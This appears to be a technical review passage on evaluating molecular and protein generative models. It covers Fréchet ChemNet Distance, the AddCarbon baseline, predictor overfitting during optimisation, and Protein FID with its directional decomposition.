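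Laboratory results are the final standard, but *3DOpt*, a benchmark for molecular design, notes that making and testing molecules is too slow and expensive for routine comparisons between methods. A cheaper substitute is to train a generator on molecules from the early stages of a finished drug project and check whether it proposes the ones chemists made later. *On The Difficulty of Validating Molecular Generative Models Realistically* reports such a test, in which only 0.21% of the 5,000 top-scoring generated molecules matched later compounds in public projects, and 0.04% in a company's own projects. These figures are hard to interpret because a design the chemists never tried might have been just as good as the ones they made.

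No published study appears to have correlated FCD with chemists' preferences, their ability to spot generated molecules, or laboratory results across generators. The closest is a control in which Özcelik and Grisoni scored molecules with known activity. FCD was lower for inactive molecules than for active ones for two of three proteins, probably because the sets differed in size. A proper test would resemble the ones for music. Chemists would judge equal-sized samples from a dozen or so generators without knowing which generator produced each molecule, and their ranking of the generators would be compared with FCD's. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports FCD as a measure of similarity to a reference set but doesn't show whether that similarity goes with quality.

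Researchers tend to use FCD as an early check. Tariq, Haleem and Uddin (2026), in *Data-driven design and screening of novel Klebsiella pneumoniae carbapenemase-2 β-lactamase inhibitors*, trained a generator on 2.3 million molecules from ChEMBL to look for compounds that could restore the effect of certain antibiotics. They report an FCD of 0.93 as evidence that the output resembles known drug-like molecules. Only afterwards did they screen for molecules that might bind to the bacterial enzyme. They filtered the output, used a docking program to fit 100 molecules into the enzyme's active site, and simulated the movement of the most promising ones. Four bound stably. The low FCD could not have helped find those four, because FCD describes the whole set of molecules and doesn't score them individually.

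Many papers on drug design omit FCD. According to the review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, FCD appears mainly in studies that benchmark explicitly against MOSES, and much less often in work aimed at a particular goal or protein structure.

### Adding one carbon atom

If nobody checks the molecules themselves, a generator can do well on the standard scores without designing anything. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, by Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, demonstrates this with a program called AddCarbon. The program picks a training molecule, inserts a C at a random place in its SMILES string, and outputs the result if it is a valid molecule that isn't in the training data. Given aspirin, it might return CCC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, which is aspirin with a slightly longer side chain.

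The table gives AddCarbon's results on GuacaMol, as listed in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the work. GuacaMol converts FCD to a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better, so the last column shows that score converted back to FCD.

| Program | Valid | Novel | GuacaMol score for FCD | FCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of dataset molecules | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.929 | 0.37 |
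| SMILES LSTM | 0.959 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.46 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.871 | 0.69 |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 0.870 | 0.974 | 0.863 | 0.74 |

AddCarbon beat every trained generator in the comparison except the LSTM on FCD. One extra carbon barely moves a typical molecule's embedding, so the set stays close to the reference. FCD is working as intended, since the molecules are very similar to the training data. The novelty test is the weak point because it rejects only exact copies. Measuring each molecule's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training data would show that AddCarbon produces near-copies.

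AddCarbon is still a useful baseline for new generators. *Higher-Order Molecular Grammars for Generative and Foundation Models in Chemistry* (2026) lists nine generators on GuacaMol, and the best has an FCD score of 0.844, below the 0.871 that AddCarbon scored in an older test. The two tests may have been run differently, since training molecules score 0.961 in the newer table but dataset copies scored only 0.929 in the older one. If anything, that difference should favour the newer generators.

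The same table shows why FCD is worth reporting despite this loophole. One generator writes its molecules in SELFIES, a notation in which every string stands for a valid molecule. It looked nearly perfect on validity and novelty, with all its outputs valid and 99.7% novel, but its FCD score was only 0.399, equivalent to a distance of 4.6.

Generators usually have to trade novelty against FCD, and AddCarbon avoids this only because its novelty is trivial. Mahmood, Mansimov and colleagues (2021), in *Masked graph modeling for molecule generation*, varied the sampling settings of several models trained on the small molecules in QM9. The correlation between novelty and the GuacaMol score for FCD across these settings was −0.95 for their own model and −0.99 for three models that generate SMILES. The same trade-off appeared on ChEMBL. Settings that yield more new molecules also make the output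 less like the training data, so a developer can improve FCD just by choosing settings that yield fewer.

For models that assign probabilities, Renz and colleagues recommend a different test, which measures how much probability the model assigns to real molecules it has not seen. A program that only edits training molecules would do badly because it could not have produced most of these unseen molecules. But the results of this test can conflict with FCD. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues trained molecule-generating models of many sizes. They measured how well each model predicted unseen molecules in bits per molecule (fewer is better) and computed FCD on 30,000 samples from it.

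| Training data | Change in model size (parameters) | Bits per molecule | FCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubChem | 5 million to 32 million | 54.1 to 48.1 (better) | 2.8 to 5.1 (worse) |
| ChEMBL | 0.5 million to 32 million | Improved | 3.13 to 0.22 (better) |
| MOSES | 0.5 million to 32 million | Improved | 1.82 to 0.14 (better) |

The measures agreed on the two smaller collections but not on PubChem, where the larger model predicted real molecules better and generated a less typical set. Neither measure was a good guide to how well a model could design molecules. When Balaji and colleagues tuned the models to produce molecules with particular computed properties, those with about 5 million parameters did almost as well as those with a billion, even though prediction kept improving with size.

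Computed targets can mislead too. In a second experiment, Renz and colleagues split the known active and inactive molecules for each of three proteins into halves. They trained one activity predictor on the first half and let three generators optimise their molecules against it. Two other predictors, which the generators never used, served as controls. One was trained on the first half with a different random seed, and the other was trained on the second half.

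In every case, the score under optimisation rose faster than both control scores, and the score from the second half sometimes stalled or fell. The generators were partly exploiting quirks of one predictor instead of finding features that make molecules active. Many of the highest-scoring molecules contained reactive groups or chains of atoms that chemists could not realistically make. The predicted shares of active molecules for TRACER and its rivals may also be too high, because a generator tuned against a predictor scores higher on that predictor than it should.

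### What a SMILES string leaves out

FCD is calculated from SMILES strings, which record which atoms are bonded to each other but not their positions in space. This matters for generators that produce three-dimensional structures, because a drug has to fit into a pocket of its target protein. If a generator listed the bonds correctly but placed every atom at random, its FCD would be the same as if every position were perfect.

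Buttenschoen and colleagues therefore checked the geometry of their 3D generators separately with the program PoseBusters. It compares bond lengths and angles with known values, checks that aromatic rings and double bonds are flat, and checks for overlapping atoms and extreme strain. The limits are generous, with bond lengths allowed to be off by 25%, so a carbon–carbon single bond, normally about 1.54 ångströms long, would pass at 1.2 or 1.9.

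SemlaFlow and EQGAT-diff tied for the best FCD to the training data, at 5.1, but SemlaFlow produced more valid molecules. Before the clean-up, 87.5% of its molecules were valid, compared with 59.7% of EQGAT-diff's. After it, the figures were 93.1% and 84.2%. The gap came partly from faulty bonding and partly from faulty geometry. Only 82.5% of EQGAT-diff's original structures passed the geometry tests, and FCD could not reflect any of those tests. A 3D generator needs both FCD and validity checks, since GCDM had the most valid molecules but the worst FCD.

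### A Fréchet distance for protein shapes

Protein designers care even more about shape. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids. Much of a typical fold consists of spirals called alpha helices and flat, multi-strand structures called beta sheets. Many generators produce only the folded backbone and leave the choice of amino acids to another program.

The usual test for a generated protein backbone is designability. One program proposes amino-acid sequences for the backbone, a second predicts how they would fold, and the backbone passes if at least one predicted structure closely matches it. Helices are easy to design because they depend mostly on bonds between nearby amino acids, whereas sheets require distant parts of the chain to line up. A generator can therefore score well by producing almost only helices.

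Faltings, Stark and colleagues (2025) found in *Protein FID* that this test is no longer adequate for judging generators. About a quarter of the 1,024 real proteins they tested failed, while the generator MultiFlow passes 99% of the time for proteins of similar length. Because the test is meant to measure realism, a generator that passes more often than real proteins has probably been tuned to it.

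Their alternative, Protein FID, is a Fréchet distance to a set of real proteins. They compute it as follows:

1. They give each structure to ESM3, a large model trained on proteins, with the amino-acid sequence hidden so that only the shape of the backbone counts. ESM3 returns a list of numbers for each amino acid.
2. They average these lists to get 1,536 numbers per protein.
3. They reduce the 1,536 numbers to 32 with PCA, because nearly all the variance lies in a few directions and the full calculation was numerically unstable.
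4. They compute the Fréchet distance to 4,991 varied structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures.

The team fits the PCA to the real and generated proteins together, so a feature that occurs only in generated proteins can survive the reduction. But this gives each generator its own set of directions, so scores for different generators do not come from exactly the same space. The ranking of generators stayed the same with as few as 4 dimensions or 50 structures, which suggests that the effect is small for the models tested.

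Protein FID rose steadily as the team added random noise to the positions of atoms in real proteins. It also rose when they replaced real structures with poor predictions, made by running AlphaFold 3 without the related sequences it normally uses. These predictions scored about 19 times as high as the real structures, but only about 6 times as high when the team kept the lists for separate amino acids instead of averaging them. They suspect that the predictions were right in local detail but wrong in overall shape, which the averaged version captures better.

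In a test of sensitivity to variety, removing whole families of similar structures from a set of proteins raised the score faster than removing the same number of proteins at random, and removing broad families raised it faster than removing narrow ones. Designability cannot detect this loss of variety.

In the main comparison, three generators (MultiFlow, RFdiffusion and Chroma) scored much worse than 467 real proteins that do not overlap with the reference. The generated structures were also simpler. Faltings and colleagues counted how many helices and strands lie between two parts of the chain that touch. The average was 7.6 in real proteins and between 1.9 and 4.0 in generated ones. Changing one of MultiFlow's sampling settings improved its Protein FID and made its structures more complex and varied, but lowered their designability.

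Protein FID has the same main gap as FCD, because nobody has shown that generators with better scores produce more proteins that work in the laboratory. Faltings and colleagues quote an experimental success rate of 3% for structures from a generator with far higher computed scores, which shows why such a test is needed.

The choice of encoder is also still open. *Proteina* (2025) introduced a similar score, the Fréchet Protein Structure Distance, whose encoder is a network trained to classify protein folds. The paper justifies this choice with the same argument used for FID, that a network able to tell fine categories apart must have learned a detailed description of the data.

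### Missing sheets or too much regularity

Faltings and colleagues partly attributed generators' high scores to missing beta sheets. They estimated that the MultiFlow proteins that raised its score most were large bundles of helices. They noted that some of the other proteins that raised the score contained sheets, so a lack of sheets could not be the whole explanation.

Lee and Kim examined the question with directional Fréchet distances. They generated 467 backbones with a newer model, La-Proteina, and found that one of the 32 directions accounted for 66% of its Protein FID, and the next two for 14% and 4%. To interpret these directions, they built concept directions from a library of real protein parts. One ran from proteins made mainly of helices to proteins made mainly of sheets. The others represented ten geometric properties, such as length, compactness and the share of coil, which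 is the irregular chain between helices and strands.

The leading direction corresponded mostly to a lack of coil, and Lee and Kim named it structural regularity. La-Proteina's backbones were more regular than real ones, by more than three standard deviations on average. The alpha-versus-beta direction accounted for only 5.5% of the distance, although 58% of the generated proteins had no beta sheet. Along the second and third directions, the averages matched, but the generated proteins had only 5% and 16% of the real variance, so they were much alike in features that vary widely in nature.

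The contrast between 66% and 5.5% overstates the case for regularity, because Lee and Kim's method found the leading direction by searching for the largest share, whereas they fixed the alpha-versus-beta direction in advance. The coil direction, also fixed in advance, is a fairer comparison. Its cosine similarity to the leading direction is −0.46. The share along any direction is an average of the shares along the 32 main directions, weighted by squared cosine similarity, so coil must account for at least $0.46^2\times66\%\approx14\%$ of the distance. The other main directions each have a share of 14% or less, so coil can account for at most about 25%. That is several times the alpha-versus-beta share, but well below 66%.

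The two concepts are also hard to separate. In real proteins, the alpha-versus-beta direction is almost exactly opposite to the helix direction (similarity −0.98), and the helix direction is almost exactly opposite to the coil direction (−0.96). The direction from helices towards sheets is therefore nearly the same as the direction towards more coil, with a similarity of at least 0.88. A protein that is nearly all helix has both too few sheets and too little coil. Lee and Kim acknowledge that their concepts overlap and that the weights in their fit can shift between them.

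Their result shows that a shortage of beta sheets, as they define it, explains little of La-Proteina's score. They did not analyse MultiFlow, RFdiffusion or Chroma, so the result doesn't settle what raised those models' scores. Adding beta sheets to La-Proteina's output might therefore improve its Protein FID only slightly if the new structures were as unnaturally tidy as the old ones.
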